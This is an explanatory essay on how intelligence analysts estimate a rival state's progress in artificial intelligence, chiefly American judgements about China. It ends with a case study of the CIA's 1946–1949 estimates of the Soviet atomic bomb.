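# Estimating a rival state's progress in artificial intelligence

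## What an intelligence estimate is, and why rival AI programmes call for one

An intelligence estimate is a government's reasoned but uncertain judgement about something a foreign state hides or has not yet done. Governments have long made such estimates of rival armies and weapons programmes, and competition between the United States and China has led them to do the same for artificial intelligence (AI). Officials deciding on a budget or a trade ban ask analysts how far along the rival is and how sure they are of that judgement. Most publicly available estimates of AI progress are American judgements about China.

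Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who chaired the Board of National Estimates at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) from 1952 to 1967, wrote in 1968 that "estimating is what you do when you do not know." In that essay, which the CIA reprinted in *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994), he distinguished estimates from basic intelligence, which is reference material like that in an almanac, and current intelligence, which is news. Those two consist mainly of what someone has found out, while an estimate starts from the facts and draws conclusions that go beyond them.

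Kent pictured an estimate as a pyramid with facts at its base. A photograph shows an aircraft, for example, and the aircraft is a bomber. From there the analyst reasons upward to how far and how fast the bomber flies and with what load. The evidence runs out before the top, and he may then either commit to a figure or offer a range. Kent also described a disreputable way to finish, in which the analyst foresees that the conclusion will hurt his department's budget or his own standing and reworks the argument to reach a safer one. In AI, the base might consist of chip sales and the test scores of models that anyone can download, and the apex might be the ability of a foreign laboratory's best unpublished model, so the analyst would have to get much of the way by reasoning alone.

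In the United States the most formal product of this kind is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agreed written judgement of all the intelligence agencies on one question. The CIA set up an office to write NIEs in 1950, after it had failed to foresee the Korean War. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2011), the National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts under the Director of National Intelligence, now starts the process by circulating terms of reference. One or more analysts then write a draft, senior officials from every agency go over it, and the agency heads review the result. Agencies that disagree can put their own view in the text or a footnote. In May 2025 the Director dismissed the council's acting chairman and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, as the International Business Times reported, and Griffin, in *Estimating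 the estimators* (2026), reports that more senior staff left in June 2026.

Unlike a forecast, much of an intelligence estimate may be about the present. The number of warheads a rival has now can be as uncertain as the number it will have in five years. When a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) covers the future, it includes a judgement about the likely course of events, and sometimes about more than one possible course.

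NIEs cover only the foreign side, a limit that matters a good deal for AI. A study that compares both sides is called a net assessment. The Congressional Research Service gives an example of what happens without one. In late 1990, American intelligence analysts judged that a war to drive Iraq from Kuwait would last at least six months and cause many casualties, and several senators voted against the war largely on that basis. The ground fighting ended within days. A former committee staffer complained that nobody had told the senators what American forces would bring, including stealth aircraft. Answering "Who is ahead in AI?" takes a net assessment, and the government does not have the American half of the answer readily available. Amy Zegart, a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, remarked on a podcast that American AI companies now work in secret and do not publish what they find (Economy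 and Zegart, 2025).

### Secrets, and things nobody knows yet

In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent imagined an officer reporting on aerial photographs. The officer first says that a new airfield has a 10,000-foot runway, which the photographs clearly show. He then says that it is almost certainly a military airfield. People on the ground know whether it is, but his evidence makes him only about 90 percent sure. Finally, he says that the country will probably lengthen the runway. The country's own leaders may not have decided this yet, in which case even a spy could not find out the answer.

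Joseph Nye, a former chairman of the National Intelligence Council, distinguished secrets, which a spy could steal, from mysteries, which are not yet settled. In his *Testimony* of 1996, he gave the size of a Soviet missile's warhead as an example of a secret. His example of a mystery was whether Boris Yeltsin would still govern Russia in a year, which even Yeltsin did not know. AI programmes involve many of both. The number of chips in a Chinese data centre is a secret, because someone already knows it. How well a model will perform is a mystery before its training begins, both to the laboratory planning it and to foreign analysts. Nye thought that agencies good at stealing secrets tend to overrate them. These agencies have a few valuable details but lack the overall picture, which usually comes from open sources.

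Neither sort of question can be answered with certainty, so the analyst should give the official the odds. Ordinary words are a poor way to express them. In March 1951 an NIE called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A State Department planner asked Kent what that meant, and Kent said about a 65 per cent chance, far higher than the planner had supposed. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase with him, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. He proposed a fixed scale, on which "almost certain" meant about 93 per cent, "probable" about 75 and "probably not" about 30, but he never got the agencies to adopt it.

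A probability does not show how confident the analyst is in it. We can be completely confident that a tossed coin has an even chance of landing heads. An analyst with a single doubtful report from a foreign laboratory might also say "about even", but the next report could change that to one in ten. American rules therefore require analysts to state their confidence as well as the likelihood. According to the National Intelligence University, the rules did not define confidence, and the agencies disagreed about what should count as high, moderate or low.

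### How estimates go wrong

Most of the terms for errors in intelligence estimates come from studies of surprise attack. Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor*, a history of the Japanese attack of 1941, distinguishes signals, the evidence that points to what the rival will actually do, from noise, the much larger body of evidence that points elsewhere. Washington had the signals, but they were scattered among several agencies, where bureaucracy slowed some and security restrictions kept others out of reach. They were also mixed with evidence that Japan would move south or into Siberia. The book's foreword attributes the failure to "a poverty of expectations", because officials watched a few dangers that were familiar rather than likely.

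In AI, most of the noise that analysts must sort through is public. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) argues that scientific papers, patents and commercial activity give ample early warning of new technology, and that the hard part is sorting them. (Langan Riekhof is the official who lost her post at the National Intelligence Council.) This seems right for methods that researchers publish, but less so for capabilities that a laboratory has not disclosed.

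A rival can also hide evidence, as when a government closes a site to visitors. This is called denial. Deception is supplying false evidence, as Russia did when it made its preparations to invade Ukraine in 2022 look like training exercises. Analysts who have encountered either one start to see it even where it is absent. Iraq had concealed weapons work in the past, and the NIE of October 2002 judged that it was hiding large parts of a continuing programme. American troops found no such programme. Once analysts expect concealment, they stop treating a photograph that shows no weapons work as evidence that there is none. Anyone watching a foreign AI laboratory that has released nothing for six months could make the same mistake, because the silence is consistent both with the laboratory being stuck and with it holding something back.

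Mirror-imaging is the assumption that a rival will proceed as one's own side did or would. Kent's board argued in September 1962 that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. Langan Riekhof and Lin observe that the shock came from Moscow daring to send the missiles, which were not themselves new. An estimator who finds a risk absurd easily assumes that the rival does too. In AI the assumption is more technical. If American laboratories advanced by buying more and better chips, an American analyst may assume that Chinese laboratories can advance only that way.

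### When a surprise is strategic

Langan Riekhof and Lin define a strategic technological surprise as a development in technology that unexpectedly overturns core planning assumptions, changes a strategic field and so requires a major response. Their cases include the Soviet atomic bomb of 1949, which came earlier than American estimators expected, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. They also list the weapons that were expected but never found in Iraq, so an overestimate can also lead to a strategic surprise. Americans made a similar overestimate in the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when they feared a Soviet missile force far larger than the one that existed.

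Langan Riekhof and Lin accept that requiring a major response makes whether a surprise is strategic "a somewhat discretionary decision", because policymakers choose how to react. Nobody had thought a satellite impossible before the Soviet Union launched the first one, Sputnik, in 1957. But Washington was shocked that a country it considered backward had done it first, and within a year it had founded a new agency for advanced military research. The size of an uproar is therefore a poor measure of how badly the analysts did. Under this definition, only decision-makers count as surprised, and they may have received a warning and ignored it because it came too early or did not suit their plans.

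The model of surprise attack is a poor general account of AI's dangers. At Pearl Harbor, Japan knew the plan and kept it from the United States. When a company trains a model that turns out to be capable of something dangerous, no enemy has hidden the danger from the company, which discovers it in testing or afterwards. Langan Riekhof and Lin allow for this when they write that technology can disrupt a society without anyone intending it.

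The older picture fits competing states better. Someone in the rival state knows how many chips the programme has and how its best model scored last week, but their government may have reasons to keep this secret, including theft. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, reports former officials' testimony that American agencies have not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology. A state might also understate its progress to avoid provoking tighter export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to named countries. Or it might exaggerate its progress to impress investors and allies, or to discourage a rival from competing at all. These motives distort the visible evidence in opposite directions, and an analyst seldom knows which ones apply.

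### What there is to estimate

An AI programme needs specialised chips, electricity to run them, data, researchers and methods. The chips do the calculations that train a model, and the total number of operations used is the model's training compute. The data include text, code and images, and may include the outputs of a stronger model, a practice called distillation. Methods are the know-how for getting a more capable model from the same chips. They are hard to observe because, as Zegart said, much of the skill is inside people's heads. She would like a map of the world's AI researchers to go with the Pentagon's maps of missiles and tanks.

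All of this produces models, and the most capable ones at any time are called frontier models. A developer may release a model as open-weight, so that anyone can download its trained parameters, run it and test it. The developer may instead sell access over the internet while keeping the parameters private, or keep the model for its own use.

"How far along are they?" can therefore mean several things:

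- how good the rival's best released model is, which outsiders can test
- how good its best unreleased model is, which they cannot
- how many advanced chips it holds, which limits what it can train and how many users it can serve
- how fast its models are improving
- what it could do without foreign help, if it lost access to imported chips and to other countries' models

The last of these is easy to neglect while the help continues. Nye's example was Iran, which he thought would need about ten years to build a nuclear weapon from its own resources. Material and experts smuggled out of the collapsing Soviet Union could have shortened that time sharply, creating what he called a knee in the curve of Iran's progress. Progress can also slow abruptly when outside help stops.

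Suppose that two countries, A and B, test their models on the same scale. A's best released model scores 60 and B's scores 54. A has been gaining one point a month, so it reached 54 six months ago. Those six months are B's capability lag, the time between one country reaching a level of measured ability and its rival reaching it. But B has an unreleased model that scores 63, while A's best unreleased model scores 61. A owns five times as many chips. B's released models gain a point and a half a month, which would close the gap in a year. A third of that gain comes from distilling A's models, and if A found a way to stop it, B would improve only as fast as A and never catch up. So A is ahead on released models and chips, while B is ahead on unreleased models and, as long as it can distil A's models, on speed.

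Real disputes follow the same pattern. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese models perform near the frontier, and also that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. These findings are compatible because the first concerns released models and the second concerns what China could do alone. The headline of ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes China as closing the technology gap but does not specify which gap. The two countries may also have different goals. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, industry constraints and Beijing's policy are pushing Chinese developers to pursue other kinds of progress. A single table of test scores could easily miss these.

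## What the United States and China hide about their AI, and what can be seen

Much of the secrecy in AI is commercial. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not let anyone download their best models. They sell access by subscription or through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send questions to a model on the company's servers. Their business depends on keeping the models' parameters secret, as Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) explains. The companies worry mainly about competitors, but their secrecy also keeps information from the Chinese government and, to some extent, the American one. The Washington Times (2025) reported that policymakers in Washington were slowly acknowledging how little they knew about what happens inside private laboratories.

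Commercial secrets often don't last long. To earn money from a model, a company has to let customers use it, and those customers can then measure how good it is. A government can also require companies on its own territory to tell it more. State secrets may last for decades, since an agency that uses a model to break codes doesn't need to sell access to it. A rival can learn those secrets only through spies, intercepted messages or an agreement that lets each side inspect the other.

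Other facts look secret but are only obscure, because they appear in Chinese or in places that few foreign analysts read. ETO's *U.S. takes a cut of H200 sales* (2026), an issue of a digest of Chinese technology news, included two items that had appeared in the Chinese trade press, a laboratory's announcement of a system for training models without foreign chips and a report on the manufacturing process behind a new Huawei phone chip. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is the Chinese government's first direct reply to the accusation that the start-up Moonshot AI had distilled American models. Paying people to read and translate such sources costs far less than spying, but an agency that mistakes an obscure fact for a secret may try to steal it anyway.

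### Unreleased models

A laboratory often has a better model than the one it sells. It needs time to test the new model and find the computing power to serve it, and until then it has good reason to keep the model secret from competitors. In 2026 the US and Chinese governments also began helping to decide who may use the strongest models.

In early June the US Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's latest models because of their hacking ability. It had lifted the controls by early July, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a think-tank brief. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the department had apparently never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its parameters or source code, as a controlled item. The department also counted giving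 a foreigner access to the model as an export.

Beijing was soon considering something similar. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) describes meetings at which the Chinese commerce ministry and large technology companies discussed restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, open and closed, including unreleased ones. According to Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026), Beijing was imitating Washington. It knew that Washington was working with the companies to control who got dangerous models such as Anthropic's Mythos, and it wanted the same power.

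In October the Chinese ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover models deployed abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not the use of a Chinese model through an API, website or app, or anything already public. Exporters had to register certain transfers at once, before the rules were final. Within a week DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to a Chinese state-media account quoted in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

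Under the American order of June, a Chinese analyst could not lawfully query the controlled models at all, while the Chinese draft would let an American analyst keep querying models but might prevent him from downloading some new ones. Losing those downloads would matter because an analyst who has a model's parameters can run it in private as often as he likes and retrain it to see what it does without its safeguards. If he uses an API instead, the developer can see every question and can change the model or cut him off at any time.

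Holding models back also distorts comparisons of the two countries. Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model in July and releases it the following January. A Chinese laboratory finishes an equally good one in March and releases it in May. By release date China is four months behind, but by completion date it is eight months behind. In general,

true lag = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay.

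If American and Chinese laboratories wait equally long to release finished models, the delays cancel out. If American laboratories start to hold models back for longer, the American lead will look smaller than it is, and longer Chinese delays will make it look larger. Laboratories seldom publish the date on which they finished a model, so outsiders have to guess how much to correct for the delays.

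DeepSeek's V4 model shows how large the error in a single estimate can be. ABC News reports that DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. The preview of the Pro version scored 12.8 on DeepSWE, a test of how well models write software as agents, and the later official version scored 62.7, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*. An analyst who assumed the preview was DeepSeek's best would soon have been badly wrong. The scores don't show whether DeepSeek already had a much better model in April or made the improvement afterwards.

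### How open China still is

Chinese laboratories publish far more than American ones. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress, found that most Chinese laboratories release their models' code and parameters. By March 2026 other developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that Baidu, which had kept its models closed, also began to release some of its flagship models.

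In the spring of 2026 this seemed to be changing. Alibaba released three closed models within three days, as Jordamøn reported in *The open-source runway* (2026). The Taipei Times (2026) gave commercial reasons for the shift: price competition in China was fierce, two of the start-ups had shareholders to satisfy, and a company could charge more for a model that nobody else could run. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had kept its main models closed all along. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* argued that the whole industry was moving to closed models, and that the state was unlikely to spend the billions needed to stop it.

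The prediction looks too strong so far. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in July the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models, were all Chinese and open-weight. Beijing also has reasons to want open releases. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports the argument that Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to a model once its parameters are public, and that Washington cannot stop this with export controls. The October draft accordingly promises simpler licences for open-source exports.

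Still, an open model's popularity is a poor guide to what its developer is keeping back, because a developer can publish a good model to win users and charge for its best one. ChinaTalk expected this pattern, with open releases continuing somewhat below the Chinese frontier. If it becomes normal practice, anyone who judges China's progress by its downloadable models will underestimate it.

### Methods, chips and military work

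Training methods are partly public. According to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, the most popular research papers on its site in early 2026 came largely from Chinese organisations. ByteDance was among them, so a company can be fairly open about its research even when it is secretive about its models. But papers usually leave out details that would help a competitor, including failed attempts and much of what went into the training data.

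An outsider has little chance of spotting a new method while researchers are still developing it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide, which is too little for anyone to detect reliably. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a laboratory has to test them again on far more chips before it can trust them, and those larger tests are easier to notice.

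Chinese companies have a reason to hide how many advanced chips they own or rent, because the US government may cut off the supply. The Commerce Department announced new limits on 16 November 2026, and the Chinese government objected to them in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Judging by the title, the limits cover remote access, so Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad now have another reason to hide it. American companies have less to fear and boast of their data centres to investors, though they rarely disclose how much of their computing power they use to train the next model.

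Both governments hide what their armed forces and intelligence agencies do with AI, from each other and largely from their own citizens. Open-weight models make such work easier to hide, because a military can download one and run it on its own servers, where even the developer may not know about it. Outsiders may have only business connections as evidence. In 2025 the intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, published the addresses, computing capacity and main stakeholders of 207 Chinese AI data centres. The Washington Times reported that one of them, underwater off Hainan, runs assistants built on DeepSeek's models and has stakeholders with ties to the Chinese military. Those ties justify further investigation, but they don't establish whether the military uses the data centre or what it might use it for.

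The test scores of a country's AI models reveal little about its military strength. An army that has built a mediocre model into its planning and logistics may gain more than one that has an excellent model but has not worked out how to use it.

### What each kind of source can show

An estimator can combine several incomplete sources.

| Source | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
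| Papers and released models | Methods that worked, and a minimum for the laboratory's ability | Failed experiments, and whatever the laboratory is saving for its next model |
| Job advertisements | Which skills a laboratory wants, and where | Whether it filled the posts, and often which project they serve |
| Procurement notices | What a ministry or army unit wants to buy, and sometimes the price | Whether the product arrived or worked; purchases too sensitive to advertise |
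| Company filings | Revenue, research spending, large commitments | The cost and quality of single models; most of what unlisted companies do |
| Human sources | Plans, internal test scores, reasons for a delay | Anything beyond the source's own view, and whether he is honest |
| Intercepted communications | What staff tell each other in private; orders for chips | Conversations in person, and whether the speakers are right |

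Job advertisements and procurement notices reveal intentions better than results. An army unit that requests a system to sort satellite images evidently wants one and probably lacks a good one, but analysts may cite the notice two years later as proof that the army has it. Listed companies' filings are harder to misread in this way because lying in them risks prosecution, but they arrive months late and lump many projects together.

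Scher's paper lists 28 ways governments could check compliance with an international agreement to stop certain AI research. Most need the inspected country's consent, including stationing auditors in its laboratories and having an AI system review its code. Without an agreement, an estimator has far fewer options, such as encouraging whistleblowers, recruiting informants, intercepting messages, following payments for chip rentals and reading public sources. Another is to test a rival's models for gains in ability that no published method explains. Such a gain suggests a hidden method, though it could also come from better data or more chips.

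People matter so much on this list because AI research leaves few physical traces. According to Scher, chips and data centres are the only input with a notable physical footprint. Few people can advance the frontier, perhaps tens of thousands worldwide, and they tend to write down their ideas and experiments. In an earlier survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that whistleblowers and interviews were likely to work, since they can help check almost any claim about a model or how a laboratory built it.

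An informant can also make things up. An Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball falsely claimed that Iraq had mobile germ-weapon laboratories, and the US National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 included his story. An AI engineer who wants money or asylum has the same incentive to report a breakthrough, and few intelligence officers could tell from his account whether it was real.

Officials can also ask each other directly. AsiaOne reports that in September 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Each side will want to check what the other says there.

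### Limits on researchers' travel

Beijing evidently sees its AI researchers as a likely source of leaks. In 2025 the authorities told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and some engineers already had to report their foreign trips. By May 2026 some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to go abroad, according to ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report. The government had long imposed such limits on nuclear scientists and the heads of state firms, but extending them to private companies was unusual.

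In September the approval rule began to cover the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who then needed permission even for short trips, according to 黃 (2026) in *怕都跑去美國？*, a Taiwanese summary of later Bloomberg reporting. It was not a general ban, and it was unclear how many families it affected. State Council rules that took effect the same month let the government bar citizens from leaving China if they break technology export rules. A political scientist quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) said that outsiders would learn how Beijing used this power only once there were cases.

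These travel restrictions make human sources scarcer, because foreign colleagues learn a good deal in conversation at conferences and intelligence officers prefer to meet people outside their home country. Scher suggests that offers of asylum to whistleblowers should extend to their families, but families that are not allowed to travel cannot easily accept. The policy may also hurt China by prompting some engineers to leave, taking what they have learned with them. The Bloomberg report noted that ambitious engineers may decide to leave earlier in their careers, before they are important enough to need permission.

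The United States has no comparable rule for private AI researchers, whose employers rely on contracts and internal security. An American analyst should therefore be careful about interpreting absences. When a well-known Chinese researcher stops appearing at conferences, he may have joined a secret project, or an official may have refused him permission to travel. The list of people who need permission would be useful to an analyst, because officials add people to it according to how important they think each person is to the country.

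### How China judges American AI

Chinese observers can learn a good deal about American AI. American politicians and companies say a lot in public, much of it in English, which educated Chinese people learn at school, and companies publish test results when they launch a model. Chinese engineers probably know the released American models very well. If the House committee is right that Chinese laboratories extracted abilities from these models, the laboratories must have asked them an enormous number of questions and studied the answers. But they cannot download the models' parameters or test a model that its developer has withheld.

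The Chinese government's conclusions about American AI are much harder to find. Unlike the United States, China does not declassify intelligence estimates, so outsiders cannot compare its old forecasts of American progress with what happened. Chinese officials do write and speak about American AI, but usually for purposes other than assessing its progress. In a September 2026 article warning about threats to China, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of how AI could make it easier to find and exploit weaknesses in software, ABC News reported. A reader can infer from the article that the ministry takes the American models seriously, but not how many months ahead it thinks they are.

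Lower-level Chinese officials follow American policy closely. A weekly trade bulletin from a municipal centre in Shenzhen, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), listed the American ban on foreign use of two AI models in its issue of 22 June. Two weeks later the centre listed the end of the controls on Anthropic. These entries track rules and give local exporters no information about how capable the models are.

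Behaviour may be better evidence than statements. According to AsiaOne, the abilities of models like Mythos worried Beijing and led Chinese companies to try to build their own. Companies do not usually spend heavily to match something they consider a bluff. But when Washington and a developer limit access to a model, Chinese analysts have to rely more on the developer's own description, which may be exaggerated to impress investors. Analysts may also assume that Washington works like Beijing. An analyst used to ministries that summon technology companies and instruct them could mistake the June controls for part of a settled American plan, though Washington dropped them within weeks.

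### Whether so open a field needs spies

One could argue that all this leaves intelligence agencies with little to do. Anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it, which was never possible with a Soviet missile. According to Yicai Global, such models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads worldwide in a Hugging Face report of spring 2026. Chinese researchers also publish many of their methods, and competition pushes companies to release good models quickly, because an unreleased model earns nothing from customers. On this view, an American agency would learn more from a few good engineers with a test suite than from a network of informants.

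For released models that is mostly right, and it is a strong reason to spend more on testing and translation. But a release shows only the minimum level a laboratory has reached. Moonshot's launch of its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 surprised Silicon Valley, ABC News reports. Until then, outsiders could test only Moonshot's older models. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world that month. By mid-September K3 had fallen to ninth, behind newer models from four American companies, so anyone who judged American laboratories by the July ranking would have underrated them too.

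How much the hidden part matters depends on the question. A business choosing a supplier needs to know only about models it can buy. A government that wants to know whether a rival will soon be able to break into its power grid needs to know about the model the rival is still testing and who will get to use it. The laboratory can also use an unreleased model for its own research long before any customer sees it.

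Secrecy can also make relations between the two countries less stable, though neither government may intend this. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) considers a world in which states restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that gets too far ahead. It says this arrangement could be stable only if each side can see the other's projects well. Otherwise, a state may attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. The paper also lists "How can the US lead in AI capabilities be measured?" among the questions that researchers still have to answer.

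## Inferring progress from a scarce input: the Soviet atomic bomb, 1946 to 1949

The Soviet Union hid its atomic bomb programme far more thoroughly than any company now hides an AI laboratory. The security ministry ran the factories, which were deep inside the country, and Soviet physicists had stopped discussing nuclear work in public when the war began. Many of the American analysts tracking the programme came from the Manhattan Project, which had built the American bomb. Steury (2005) recounts in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that they hoped at first to rely mainly on published papers. By March 1948 CIA officers in the field were reporting that no useful scientific information was leaving the Soviet Union.

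The analysts therefore estimated how much uranium the Soviet Union could get, since no bomb programme can do without it. Dividing that supply by the amount each bomb needs gives the maximum number of bombs. Adding up the minimum time for each stage of the work gives the earliest date for the first one. Analysts now reason about AI in the same way, with advanced chips as the scarce input.

A reactor turns a little of its uranium into plutonium, which a chemical plant then extracts for the bomb. *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, a memoir by Lowenhaupt, one of the analysts on the case, gives the figures they used in 1949. Each ton of uranium would yield 200 to 400 grams of plutonium. Two large American-type reactors would need about 200 tons of uranium to start and 500 tons a year after that. Those 500 tons would yield 100 to 200 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about 17 to 33 bombs like the one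 dropped on Nagasaki, which used about six kilograms.

### The dates

The first estimate of Soviet progress toward an atomic bomb appeared on 31 October 1946, as one paragraph in a paper on Soviet weapons of all kinds. The paper warned that such projections were "at best educated guesswork". Analysts returned to the question regularly over the next three years.

| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
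|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | Some time between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 | None given |
| 15 December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951 | None given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 1 July 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these estimates. The most probable date was nearly four years too late, and the earliest date about ten months too late. Some later accounts give other figures. Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* puts the test nearly three years ahead of American experts' predictions, but the documents clearly give mid-1953 as the most probable date. Steury points out that the estimates became more precise but less accurate as the analysts worked on them. The rough range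 estimated in 1946 at least began in 1950 and gave no special weight to 1953.

The fullest statement is *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (Hillenkoetter, 1948), a memorandum that the CIA's director, Hillenkoetter, sent to President Truman in July 1948. He called mid-1950 the earliest date by which a bomb was "remotely possible". He told Truman that it was still impossible to determine how far the project had got, and that the CIA had to rely on American, British and Canadian experience to project what it knew into the future. The intelligence agencies of the State Department, the Army and the Air Force agreed with the memorandum, as did the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that ran the American programme.

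The Army's director of intelligence complained that the previous estimate, of December 1947, was optimistic and would lull its readers into a false sense of security, giving them no incentive to act. Northrup and Rock (1966) record this complaint with some amusement in *The Detection of Joe 1*, since an estimate is not meant to provide an incentive to act. But he was right that the estimate was optimistic. The analysts had been "almost certain" that there would be no Soviet bomb before 1951, which on the scale Kent later proposed implies only about a 7 per cent chance of one.

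### Uranium and the export controls

The United States controlled nearly all the known high-grade uranium ore, which is at least half uranium. Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 per cent. Roosevelt and Churchill set up a joint trust in 1944 to buy up uranium sources around the world, and after the war General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, used it to keep ore from the Soviet Union. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, argues that Groves misunderstood the science. Low-grade ore is common and yields the same metal, though refining it takes longer.

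Washington also restricted equipment. In April 1946 it put vacuum pumps on an export control list, which stopped a large order from Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in New York. In 1947 the American command in Germany stopped shipments of pumps and heat-resistant steel to the Soviet zone. Analysts believed these measures were working, and judged in March 1948 that Soviet atomic plants were running close to capacity because they lacked laboratory equipment. Steury thinks this belief probably explains why the expected date slipped towards 1953. Hillenkoetter's memorandum seemed to confirm the belief, reporting that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. Lowenhaupt, who helped to apply the controls, later doubted whether they had slowed the Soviet programme at all. He was sure only that they had forced Soviet-bloc industry to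 make more kinds of equipment for itself.

The ore estimate rested on prewar geological surveys, which seemed scientifically solid but omitted deposits in the Urals that the Soviet Union was mining by 1946. Western analysts had no direct evidence of those mines and knew only that a German mining expert was prospecting near Tashkent, in Central Asia. As late as July 1949, according to a State Department note sent with that month's estimate, they thought most Soviet ore came from Saxony and Czechoslovakia and expected the Saxon deposits to run out in about a year.

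In the summer of 1948 the CIA concluded from geologists and field reports that Soviet uranium reserves were larger than it had supposed. Hillenkoetter raised his estimate of the maximum Soviet stockpile for 1955 to 20 bombs if the first came in 1953 and 50 if it came in 1950. His memorandum also moved the earliest date for a first bomb from 1951 to mid-1950, but it attributed only the larger stockpile to the new ore figures. In June 1947 the analysts had estimated that the Soviet Union already had 514 tons of uranium oxide, which contains over 400 tons of uranium, and one large reactor needed only about 100 tons to start. By these figures, the ore supply could limit how many bombs the Soviet Union built but could hardly delay the first.

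Turning ore into pure metal and building the reactors were the steps that could delay the bomb. The analysts had much less evidence about these steps, but their confidence about the ore seems to have made them confident about these too.

### The calcium from Bitterfeld

In December 1946 a chemical engineer volunteered to the Americans in Berlin that a former I. G. Farben plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for shipment to the Soviet Union. By mid-January further sources had confirmed the report and added that the Russians wanted 30 tons a month of calcium so pure that the plant would have to distil it.

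Calcium can strip the oxygen or fluorine from a uranium compound and leave the metal. German chemists had made uranium this way during the war, and one of them, Nikolaus Riehl, had since gone to work for the Soviet Union with his team. But calcium also had ordinary uses, so Lowenhaupt and his colleagues checked those. American firms made only three to five tons a year for non-atomic purposes, about a hundredth of what the Russians had ordered. (Steury gives this figure as total American output.) Wartime Germany had used far more, including about five tons a month in radio tubes and 20 tons of calcium alloys for railway bearings, but none of it was nearly as pure as the calcium in the Soviet order. Purity matters in a reactor because traces of some elements, boron above all, absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction.

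The evidence kept improving. In July 1947 a source with access to the plant's records provided a bill of lading for three rail cars of calcium bound for Elektrostal, a town east of Moscow. Riehl's letters home had already shown that he was there. By the end of the year an American laboratory had analysed samples and found the distilled calcium pure enough for American reactors. British intelligence soon had an agent at Bitterfeld who supplied monthly shipping figures, box by box.

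The analysts calculated that 30 tons of calcium a month could produce about 60 tons of uranium metal. In theory, a ton of calcium can produce about three tons of uranium, because two calcium atoms (combined atomic weight 80) free one uranium atom (atomic weight 238). The analysts' figure of two tons leaves room for waste. At 60 tons a month, the Soviet Union would have taken about three years to use up the 2,200 tons of reserves that the analysts assumed it had.

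In their report of 1 June 1947, the analysts wrote that the calcium appeared to point to two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts, but that Soviet ore could not support a project of that size. They judged from their "best information" that the programme was not going well and had made only enough metal for a very small test reactor. They thus used an estimate based on old geological surveys to correct one based on current shipments. Lowenhaupt calls this hubris. In his account, nobody considered that the Russians might be planning with full knowledge of their engineering needs and that the American estimate of their ore might be too low.

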